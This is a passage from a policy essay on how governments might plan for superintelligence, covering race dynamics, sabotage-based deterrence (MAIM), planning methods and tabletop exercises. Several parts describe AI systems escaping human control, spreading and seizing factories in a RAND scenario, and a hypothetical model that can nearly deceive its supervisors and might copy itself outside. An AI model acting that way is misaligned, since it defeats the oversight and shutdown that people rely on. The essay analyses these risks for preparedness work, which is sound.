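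Secret plans may fill some of the gap. Ellis did not disclose specifics about the CIA, the NSA's tests of models are classified, and Trump's June memorandum on military AI was to have a classified annex. The table therefore shows the least that governments have done, especially their intelligence agencies. But a plan for loss of control cannot be entirely secret, because people outside the government would have to do much of the work. A data centre manager who is supposed to cut off a model, for example, needs to know beforehand whose order to obey. Legislators who cannot see the plan could ask the companies that run data centres whether they have been told.

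## The danger that planning starts a race

Governments might do more harm by planning for superintelligence than by ignoring it. Security establishments spend much of their time on rivals, so officials persuaded by warnings about superintelligence may conclude that their own country has to build it first. A rival that noticed would speed up too. Developers on both sides would have less time for safety tests, and officials would classify information that outside researchers need to spot mistakes.

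The objection that planning could start a race gets stronger as superintelligence becomes more plausible, while most other objections to planning get weaker, because a prize that looks real is more tempting to race for. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three ways a race could go wrong: the country that starts it could lose, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of the winner's AI. Countries have lost arms races before and have feared that they would end in war, but losing control is a new risk, because missiles don't act until somebody launches them.

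### How an issue becomes a security issue

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In this theory, someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of the state, or of something else that people value. If the audience agrees, the government can use measures it would otherwise struggle to justify, such as secrecy, emergency powers or spending without much debate. Calling something a security threat therefore has consequences whether or not the threat is real. For example, after President Ronald Reagan declared the drug trade a threat to national security in 1986, the armed forces took on more of what had mostly been police work.

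Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* treats securitisation as a matter of degree, with the Manhattan Project at one extreme and consumer electronics near the other. In March 2025, Leicht saw little sign that the American government was taking over AI. Military contracts were small, and when President Trump presented a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked mostly about civilian uses. Yet many writers treated a takeover as inevitable, and Leicht feared that their prediction would come true because officials, funders and researchers were rearranging their work to suit it.

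Some of the people making the prediction also stood to gain. AI companies that became defence contractors would be hard for newcomers to displace. Safety advocates might find Republicans more willing to regulate a strategic weapon than a commercial product.

Leicht also warns that securitisation is hard to undo. The Manhattan Project is a good example. It began largely out of fear of a German bomb, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany did not have one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and finished the weapon.

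Since Leicht wrote, the American government has given its security agencies a much larger part in AI policy. It is hard to tell how much the predictions contributed. Officials seem to have responded more to Claude Mythos than to essays, and a model that can hack banks would concern security agencies regardless of what anyone wrote. But defending against such a model mainly requires better software and earlier warning. It does not by itself require a race to superintelligence, so there is still a choice about what kind of security issue AI becomes.

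### The case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide the equivalent of billions of tireless scientists, who could do decades of weapons research in a few years. In the 1991 Gulf War, he notes, an American-led coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He expects China to compete by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms.

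Safety is central to Aschenbrenner's argument, and he agrees that a close race would be terrible for it. A country two months ahead could not risk stopping, but one two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, perhaps by pausing for six months to check that its systems were trustworthy. He doubts that a treaty could do the same job, because either side might break it and reach superintelligence before the other could respond. He expected the American government to become heavily involved in building AGI by 2027 or 2028.

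The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, reached a similar conclusion that November. It recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). The commission wanted AI and data centre companies to get long-term government contracts and priority for their supplies. A government can reasonably hesitate to leave the outcome to the market if a decisive technology is possible and a hostile power might get it.

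Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and then accept American terms. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in Washington. A lead makes AI safer only if the government is willing to use the extra time for safety work. The Trump administration had announced that it wanted dominance and had shown little concern for alignment. The administration's task force has since obtained voluntary promises from companies to monitor alignment, but has not said when it would accept a delay.

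The Gulf War is also a selective example. The United States had an even greater technological advantage in Afghanistan, and left after twenty years with the Taliban back in power.

Aschenbrenner's plan looks different to foreign governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers why they might fear an American lead in powerful AI, including the fear that the United States would use it to end their countries' existence, which the paper calls "trampling". National security and international security can therefore conflict. A lead would make Americans safer if no other country reacted to it, but a reaction could make everyone less safe, including Americans. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a lead long enough to allow a pause, and a lead that long is also the kind most likely to frighten China into attacking.

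### Why fear of disaster may not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show why the danger of losing control might not make governments cautious.

Let *V* be the value of acting first, *I* the cost of acting, *D* the loss in a disaster and *s* the chance that acting succeeds. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back survives. Striking first is worthwhile only if *sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I* is greater than zero, which means that

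*V* > (*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*)/*s*.

The worse a nuclear war would be, the larger the prize must be to justify a strike. In the AGI race, the paper assumes that waiting makes a state no safer, because its rival will go ahead and run the same risk. The expected loss from disaster is then the same whether the state races or waits, so it cancels out of the comparison. In a simplified version, the condition becomes *V* > *I*/*s*.

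Suppose the loss from acting is 1 unit, the loss from disaster is 100, and acting has a 90% chance of success. The prize must exceed about 12 units to justify a nuclear strike, but only 1.1 to justify racing. If the loss from disaster were ten times larger, the nuclear threshold would rise to about 112 and the racing threshold would stay at 1.1.

Everything depends on the assumption about the rival. If there is a probability *q* that the rival would hold back when the first state did, the condition becomes

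*V* > (*I* + *q*(1 − *s*)*D*)/*s*.

With a *q* of one half, the threshold in the original example rises from 1.1 to 6.7. This version leaves out the harm of losing to the rival, and including it would make racing more tempting. Even so, it shows how much damage a careless intelligence estimate could do. In this model, officials who believe that China will never stop have no reason to care how dangerous superintelligence is, even if they are wrong about China.

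Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of catastrophe above 10% because falling behind seemed worse. They contrast this with the first atomic test. Before that test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and calculations put the actual chance lower.

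### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think rivals would wreck it. They picture a desert compound that satellites could easily find, staffed largely by Chinese nationals because so many leading researchers are Chinese. (The commission itself did not propose a compound.) They would rather make use of the threat of sabotage, and their argument has four steps:

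1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it could kill everyone.
2. Rivals would therefore find either outcome intolerable.
3. Advanced AI depends on enormous data centres, which rivals can find and damage.
4. A government that understands this will not try to get superintelligence alone.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its ladder of responses starts with spying and rises through secret tampering with a model's training, open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. To keep the arrangement stable, states would explain the ladder to one another, build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and allow inspections. The proposal draws on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic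 Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that each superpower remained vulnerable, and the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to look for military preparations.

Rivals have to detect a superintelligence project before they can stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud computing service. American analysts might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence and recommend sabotage. They might also miss a real breakthrough, because a better algorithm does not show up in satellite pictures. DeepSeek's cheap model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. More spying would help, but a spy who can find out how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably steal its methods too.

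Inspections could solve part of this problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to obtain them by threatening sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only through the inspections it is demanding.

The states would also need a red line, and Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. But MIRI points out that AI's share of research grows gradually, so a developer can approach the line in small steps. For example, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of a few hours doubled between March and October 2026, but nobody could say what success rate should trigger an attack by China.

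Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They did not specify how destructive, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. This is a fair point, but everyone can see when a power grid fails, and a vaguely defined act is much harder to deter when it may also be invisible.

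Sabotage might fail to stop a determined government. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one if somebody corrupts the latest version. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the simulated crises that the essay's author had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both AI programmes but stopped neither. Hendrycks and Khoja also quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that the threat of sabotage gives a government little reason to give up its project, since it would lose the project either way.

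The reply is that a government that refuses to stop still has to pay for its defences. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a large data centre could make construction take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and Khoja also claim less for the plan than its name suggests, since they want it only to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on inspections. That delay could help, but only if governments used it to negotiate.

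The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore decide that sabotaging an American data centre was more dangerous than letting it run. Most people also regard training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. For the plan to work, governments would have to reverse that view before a crisis, and each would have to know that the other had.

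Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics mostly describe dangers of a race that would exist without their plan. That is largely true of poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs, but less true of the means of sabotage. To make the threat of sabotage credible, cyber forces would have to break into each other's data centres in peacetime, and a mistake there could start the crisis the plan is meant to prevent. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Those are easier to watch and to stop, but drawing the line there would delay some of AI's benefits.

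### Whether the approach is more dangerous than the arrival

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, contains differing views on when the danger would be greatest. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks it would be greatest during the approach to AGI, when governments expect something important but cannot tell how close their rivals are. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar period between 1945 and 1962, with crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps would shorten the approach to AGI by developing it faster, with enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress. She argues that refusing to plan openly makes a crisis more likely.

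Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wrote policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Companies had sometimes held finished models back for months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test them.

Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to see what others are doing, but competition gives everyone a reason to hide it. By late 2026 AI had advanced quickly, but the strongest models were inside companies, where even the companies' own governments could not easily examine them. Rapid progress with so little visibility is close to the worst combination for both Kreps and Brundage. It suggests that governments should work on openness before they consider speeding anything up.

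The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubts that AGI would give anyone the decisive victory that makes the race frightening. An attacker would have to destroy almost all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, without being able to rehearse. The enemy could use decoys, move its launchers at random or even keep missile submarines in a large lake such as Lake Superior, where foreign navies could not hunt them. If Fearon is right, coming second would be unpleasant but survivable, and the *V* in the race formula is smaller than Aschenbrenner thinks.

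Karl Mueller of RAND adds that leaders act on what they believe. A president who wrongly thought the country's deterrent was about to fail might still order an attack. Security institutions know better than anyone how well their own submarines can hide, and could help by telling the president before a crisis.

### The missile gap

Those institutions have also made such fears worse. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, some American analysts predicted that it would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. The US Air Force, which wanted missiles, generally gave the highest figures, while the army and navy gave much lower ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961, analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers based on satellite photographs. The true number was about four, and the United States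 was ahead.

The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, built up its own forces.

Rendall and colleagues suspect that something similar is happening with AI. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, since neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and China's public statements do not describe such a race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that Americans have constructed the story of a Chinese race almost entirely by themselves. The American government has also allowed some exports of powerful chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race.

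China may still be competing. Its companies are only months behind the American leaders, and a secret programme would not appear in public statements. But a country that wants to sell good models calls for a different response from one that is trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. Analysts who use "race" for both aims make the pursuit of dominance seem better documented than it is.

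### What would happen if security institutions stayed out

The main reply to the whole objection is that governments will notice superintelligence anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's technology, and that cyber forces routinely prepare to attack it. By December 2026 this was hardly in dispute, at least in the United States. If outside experts stayed silent, security institutions would still get involved in AI, but they would depend more on companies and contractors to understand it.

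Officials who have not thought about a danger may also panic when it arrives. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages. The two governments set up a hotline the following year. The people who negotiated the hotline and many later limits on nuclear weapons worked closely with the armed forces and intelligence agencies, because they needed to know which limits were safe to accept and how to check that the other side was keeping them.

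This history is only partly reassuring. As Brundage notes in Kreps and colleagues' collection, the superpowers set up the hotline after the crisis that showed the need for it. By then they had been building nuclear weapons for years. Security institutions can create safeguards, but they have often done so only after a scare, and a loss of control over superintelligence might not leave time to learn from it.

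### Planning that is less likely to feed a race

Whether planning starts a race depends largely on which danger the planners begin with. Going faster is the obvious remedy if they begin with the danger that a rival will win. But a laboratory accident would threaten every country, so planners who begin there have a reason to want their rivals to be careful. American officials applied similar reasoning to the electronic locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the early 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. They described the locks in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, because a stolen Soviet weapon would have endangered Americans too.

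Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety could succeed even if treaties failed, because whoever built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it. But some safety methods also make AI more useful, so governments would have to choose carefully what to share. Officials who believed the control problem was nearly solved might also feel free to go faster.

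Planners should also test claims about rivals as strictly as claims about AI. An agency could assign one group of analysts to argue that China is not racing, and ask in advance what evidence would settle the question. A sudden halt in publications by leading Chinese researchers would be stronger evidence than a speech about national greatness. The agency should estimate *q*, the chance that China would hold back if the United States did, instead of assuming it is zero.

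The missile gap suggests that governments should separate the people who monitor a danger from those who buy weapons against it. An office whose budget grows whenever China seems closer to superintelligence will be tempted to conclude that China is closer. The United States does not separate the two jobs well. The Pentagon's chief technology officer promotes military AI and is also building the system companies would use to warn the government about breaches. Separate offices would still need to talk, but a minister could hear from the analysts without going through the buyers.

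Some preparations make a country safer without threatening anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. This would involve making the AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that good risk management could also put a country ahead in the long run, because accidents, misuse and disruption reduce what it gains from AI.

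However, even resilience can alarm a rival. Protecting hospitals from hackers will threaten nobody, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard fortified data centres as a possible sign that a state is preparing to seize superintelligence for itself. Frelinger and Mueller, by contrast, want a more resilient AI industry. Governments could reduce this conflict by protecting models against theft before they protect buildings against missiles, since China and the United States both have reason to keep powerful models away from terrorists. If a government later decides to put a data centre underground, it would be wise to explain why before satellite images reveal the construction.

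## Ways to plan for an event of unknown probability

The value of hiring one analyst, hardening the power grid or racing for a lead depends on how AI develops, and nobody can give a minister reliable odds on that. Armies, oil companies and water agencies have faced similar choices for decades. Some of their methods start from an institution's existing plans, so they take little effort to try.

### Assumption-based planning

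In the late 1980s RAND was helping the US Army to think 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into one most likely future, an approach that became hopeless when the Soviet bloc collapsed. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a replacement with five steps:

1. List the assumptions on which a plan rests, including those nobody wrote down.
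2. Pick out the important ones that some plausible change could overturn within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption weakening.
4. Find shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Find hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

A signpost is a warning indicator tied to a particular assumption. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the last two steps with the example of getting to a dinner date in an unreliable car. Having the car repaired beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case the repaired one still breaks down is a hedging action.

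Suppose a ministry plans to put commercial AI in every headquarters. The plan assumes that developers can correct or switch off their models. Mills's sources inside Anthropic and OpenAI have given some reason to doubt this. A good signpost would be a developer's report that it had failed to contain a model in a test. As a shaping action, the ministry could buy only from companies that demonstrate a shutdown to its inspectors. As a hedge, each headquarters could practise working for a week without AI.

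The second step is difficult because familiar conditions seem permanent. The Army's plans had long relied on large American forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list several ways that presence could have ended, such as Europeans asking the troops to leave or the threat disappearing. Few planners would have considered the second the most plausible, but it happened. To help experts think beyond current events, RAND asked 16 of them to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army should do. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter, without anyone having to make a prediction. An officer who tried this for 2035 might ask whether people still write software, or whether governments can still buy the best AI models.

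Dewar reports that all the main American armed services have used the method, as have at least two foreign militaries, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company. In late 2000 the reviewers noticed that a manufacturer's plans depended on the economic boom continuing. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but one began before the company had finished.

Shell, the oil company, used signposts in a similar way. It was considering an expensive platform in a North Sea gas field that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit Soviet imports to 35% of the market. Shell's planners imagined that Soviet reforms might end the limit, and identified people who could lead them, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev came to power and made Aganbegyan an adviser. The success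 is impressive, but people tell the story because Shell guessed well.

Dewar and colleagues admit that no short-term result can prove that a planning method works. They suggest judging it by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test because planners may like a method that confirms what they already think. The method also depends on somebody thinking of the dangerous assumption. A ministry that has no plan for superintelligence can still use the method to look for assumptions about AI in its other plans.

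### Robust decision making

Robust decision making uses a computer to search for the futures in which a plan fails. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) recommend it for "deep uncertainty", where people do not know or cannot agree how their actions lead to results or how likely future events are. Decision-makers first set out their goals, options and main unknowns. Analysts then simulate the plan hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. Both groups compare possible improvements and their costs, and can test the improved plan the same way.

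In 2007, a water agency in southern California tested a long-range plan that had ignored climate change against 200 simulated futures. The plan cost at least 20% more than expected in about 120 of them. Costs were high when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least a tenth, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and the effects on imported water were unexpectedly severe. Reviewing supplies every five years and correcting course when necessary reduced the number of expensive futures to about 30, even with no change to the agency's early investments. The agency adopted the reviews along with more recycling and storage, which reduced the number to 25. A ministry could also review its plan for AI regularly, but it would need to do so much more often than every five years.

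The method has also changed the answer to whether a US federal guarantee for terrorism insurance would cost taxpayers money. When Congress was debating whether to renew the guarantee in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that it would cost money, but they had assumed that Congress would give uninsured owners nothing after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption along with 16 others and found that the guarantee would save money under almost any other assumption about compensation, and Congress renewed it.

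*Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) applies the approach to security policy. But the water agency had a reasonable model of how rain reaches wells. Nobody has a comparable model of how superintelligence would affect a country, and running a poor model thousands of times can make guesses look like findings.

A smaller version of the comparison can be done by hand. Suppose a country has three options for the next ten years. It can carry on as it is, prepare lightly by spending $6 billion on planning, exercises and repairs to its most exposed networks, or prepare heavily by spending $60 billion on manual backups for its power stations, hospitals and banks. The table gives invented losses in billions of dollars, including the cost of preparing.

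| Posture | AI remains a tool | A rival uses AGI against the country | An AI system escapes control | Average loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 120 | 300 | 140 | 190 |
| Prepare lightly | 6 | 90 | 150 | 82 | 40 |
| Prepare heavily | 60 | 70 | 110 | 80 | 60 |

A posture's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best posture for that future. If an AI system escapes, the loss is 150 with light preparation and 110 with heavy preparation, so the regret of light preparation is 40.

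If the three futures are equally likely, a minister who wants the lowest average loss should prepare heavily. But heavy preparation will have wasted $60 billion if AI remains a tool, whereas light preparation never does more than $40 billion worse than the best choice, so a minister who wants to avoid a large mistake should prepare lightly.

Treating the futures as equally likely is also a guess. Let *a* be the chance that AI remains a tool, and divide the remaining probability equally between the other two futures. The average losses are then

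- carry on: 210(1 − *a*)
- prepare lightly: 6*a* + 120(1 − *a*)
- prepare heavily: 60*a* + 90(1 − *a*)

Light preparation has the lowest average when *a* is between about 36% and 94%, so officials need to agree only on a range for *a*, as with the spending threshold.

Choosing the least regret has a serious weakness, because it ignores how likely each future is. If an analyst raised the loss from an escape under light preparation from 150 to 200, light preparation's largest regret would rise to 90 and this method would select heavy preparation, even if an escape were almost impossible.

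### Warning indicators

Preparing lightly is safer if somebody will notice in time that the country needs to do more. For superintelligence, four indicators seem worth watching.

| Indicator | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of research work | Developers, with outside evaluators such as METR checking the figures | Researchers may give agents only the tasks they do well |
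| Computing build-up | Satellite analysts, chip exporters and electricity companies | A cloud service may look like a secret project, and a better algorithm needs no new building |
| Models that companies withhold | Officials with a right to question companies, and whistleblowers | A model may simply be too expensive to sell |
| A rival's secrecy | Intelligence agencies and people who track scientific papers | Companies also stop publishing to protect profits |

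A halt in scientific publishing can reveal a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. But a rival that knows this story can keep its scientists publishing unimportant papers.

Nuclear programmes are easier to watch than AGI projects in other ways too. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* points out that nuclear programmes need enrichment plants and leave traces of radiation, whereas AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which exist in dozens of places. Analysts will therefore depend more on what people inside companies tell them.

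Those people may stop collecting the evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking ability, the highest danger level in its safety rules. Soon afterwards, the company dismantled the team that assesses whether models reach such levels, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026). A ministry that relied only on that team's assessments would have had to find another indicator. Companies also have a reason to report results just below any threshold that would bring in the government.

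Even an honest indicator proves less than it seems to. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that superintelligence is less than three years away. A certain sign appears 60% of the time when it is that near and 20% of the time when it is not. After seeing the sign, the analyst should raise the estimate to

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 14%.

A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the estimate to about 32%. If both signs came from the same company's press office, the second would add almost nothing. For ambiguous signposts, Dewar and colleagues similarly advise counting both the events that weaken an assumption and those that support it, and deciding beforehand how many would be enough.

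### A formal estimate, and someone paid to disagree

In the United States, the most authoritative way to combine such evidence is a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the intelligence agencies. An estimate on superintelligence could answer how likely AI is to do most AI research by 2030, whether any government is secretly trying to build superintelligence, and how much warning there would be. The agencies would state their confidence in each answer and what evidence would change it. They would also have to decide which of them was responsible for the subject.

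A formal estimate can also make a mistake look authoritative. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but invading forces found no stockpiles. Their estimate included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau about Iraq's nuclear programme, but few legislators read beyond the summary. An estimate on superintelligence should put any serious dissent on the first page.

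Some agencies assign people to argue against the prevailing view. Israeli military intelligence set up a small department to do this after the surprise attack of 1973. The department did not prevent another surprise attack in October 2023, since leaders can listen to dissent without acting on it.

Dissenters can be wrong too. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet intentions. Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way to detect submarines without listening for them, but suggested that it might have deployed one anyway. Analysts studying secret AI projects could easily make the same mistake by treating a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment.

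The team should argue the case its office finds unpopular, which may be that superintelligence could arrive within five years in a ministry that regards it as science fiction, or that progress will stall in an office full of people who expect it soon. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups had more original ideas when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate. An office that expects superintelligence soon would therefore do better to hire a skeptic such as Jon Lindsay than to ask a believer to argue his position.

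### Scenarios and exercises

Scenarios let people who disagree about what will happen consider the same possible future. *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation held with Canada's Privy Council Office in Ottawa in March 2025 for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The scenarios varied in how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

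This produced five scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI has hardly improved and the main danger is misuse, so governments should encourage adoption and strengthen cyber defences. In another, AI is advanced but still below AGI, and people gradually hand over too many decisions to it. Two scenarios involve superintelligence that people can control. In one, several actors have it and may fight an extremely fast war. In the other, a single actor has it and may become a global tyranny. In the last scenario, nobody can control the superintelligence. The organisers recommended international cooperation in all three scenarios with superintelligence, which makes it a fairly robust choice by Lempert's standard.

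Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence because the organisers chose dangers they thought governments had neglected, so that share does not imply a 60% chance of superintelligence. The organisers also wrote the scenarios before the workshop and sent participants a background paper, so the discussion is not independent evidence that the scenarios are realistic.

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants make decisions within a scenario. Each exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Girven, who described the series for RAND in 2025, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, and RAND has since reported hundreds of simulations.

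*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario about losing control of AI. Participants, playing the president's senior security advisers, first heard that unknown attackers had hijacked vehicles, drones and robots and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

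Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials. One run had eleven officials and no outside analysts, while another had one official and eleven analysts.

Every group argued about who had carried out the attack, because the best responses to each possible attacker conflicted. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan, but if an AI had escaped, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

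They also found that they lacked basic information, such as which infrastructure to disconnect first and whether the government could shut down particular systems without shutting down all of them. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI agents might have compromised the telephone and internet networks needed to coordinate a response. Some participants wanted to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

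A second RAND scenario explored the temptation to race for AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs in which China began a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year and an American company then claimed to have built it. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. An intelligence agency could study before a crisis whether the advantage would last, so that the answer would not depend on which officials were making the decision.

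In Europe, officials struggled to decide when a crisis had begun. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the danger. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

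These exercises are good evidence of what officials do not know, but not of what AI will do. RAND chose the AI's abilities and, a week into the story, told participants who was responsible for the attack, which they might never find out in a real crisis. Many participants also came because they already worked on AI or were interested in it. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise after giving participants some of the tools they asked for, which would be a better test. If groups that can quickly identify an attacker make no better decisions, the money for those tools should go elsewhere.

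An exercise also does not fix the problems it reveals. In 2019 the US health department's Crimson Contagion exercise, which simulated an influenza pandemic, exposed equipment shortages and confusion over which agency was in charge. Both problems remained when the coronavirus arrived a few months later.

### Who detects, who decides and who gets a call

After an exercise, planners have to turn its lessons into a plan. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) consider how the US government would handle an AI that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and a model that helps users make a biological weapon.

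In their loss-of-control scenario, a company has a model that makes its research two to three times faster, and then builds one that makes it ten times faster. Tests suggest that the new model can almost deceive the scientists supervising it, and safety staff fear that it will soon copy itself to outside computers. The company continues because it thinks a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. Some employees worry about national security but do not know whom in government to tell. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was that progress was about twice as fast as before, which is roughly where this scenario begins.

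Wasil and colleagues want officials to detect such a problem by interviewing AI company employees regularly, staffing a hotline with people who understand the danger, and placing inspectors inside companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. The hotline would be cheap and quick to set up. Inspectors would need a new law or the companies' consent, and might come to share the optimism of the people they work with. The American nuclear regulator limits how long its inspectors stay at one plant, partly for this reason.

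To improve the response, Wasil and colleagues propose an emergency unit that would forecast dangerous abilities and alert the president's security advisers. They also want regular drills and written plans for particular emergencies, with triggers for activating the plans. Above all, they think each agency should know its responsibilities.

In the most detailed recent proposal on authority, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, Wasinger and Yang (2026) want the Force to design systems for early warning, emergency shutdown and isolating dangerous AI operations abroad. For early warning, they would reward whistleblowers in proportion to the danger they expose and require companies to report incidents. They accept that the Force cannot build the whole system in its 120 days, but think it could choose a design and propose laws.

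Under this plan, the law would set out in advance what justifies a shutdown and who may order one. An independent body would have to approve the order quickly, the courts and Congress would review it afterwards, and it would expire automatically. These limits answer much of the worry that a president could use the power against political opponents. Data centre operators would have to be ready to stop their own machines, because data centres have generators that keep running when the grid is cut off.

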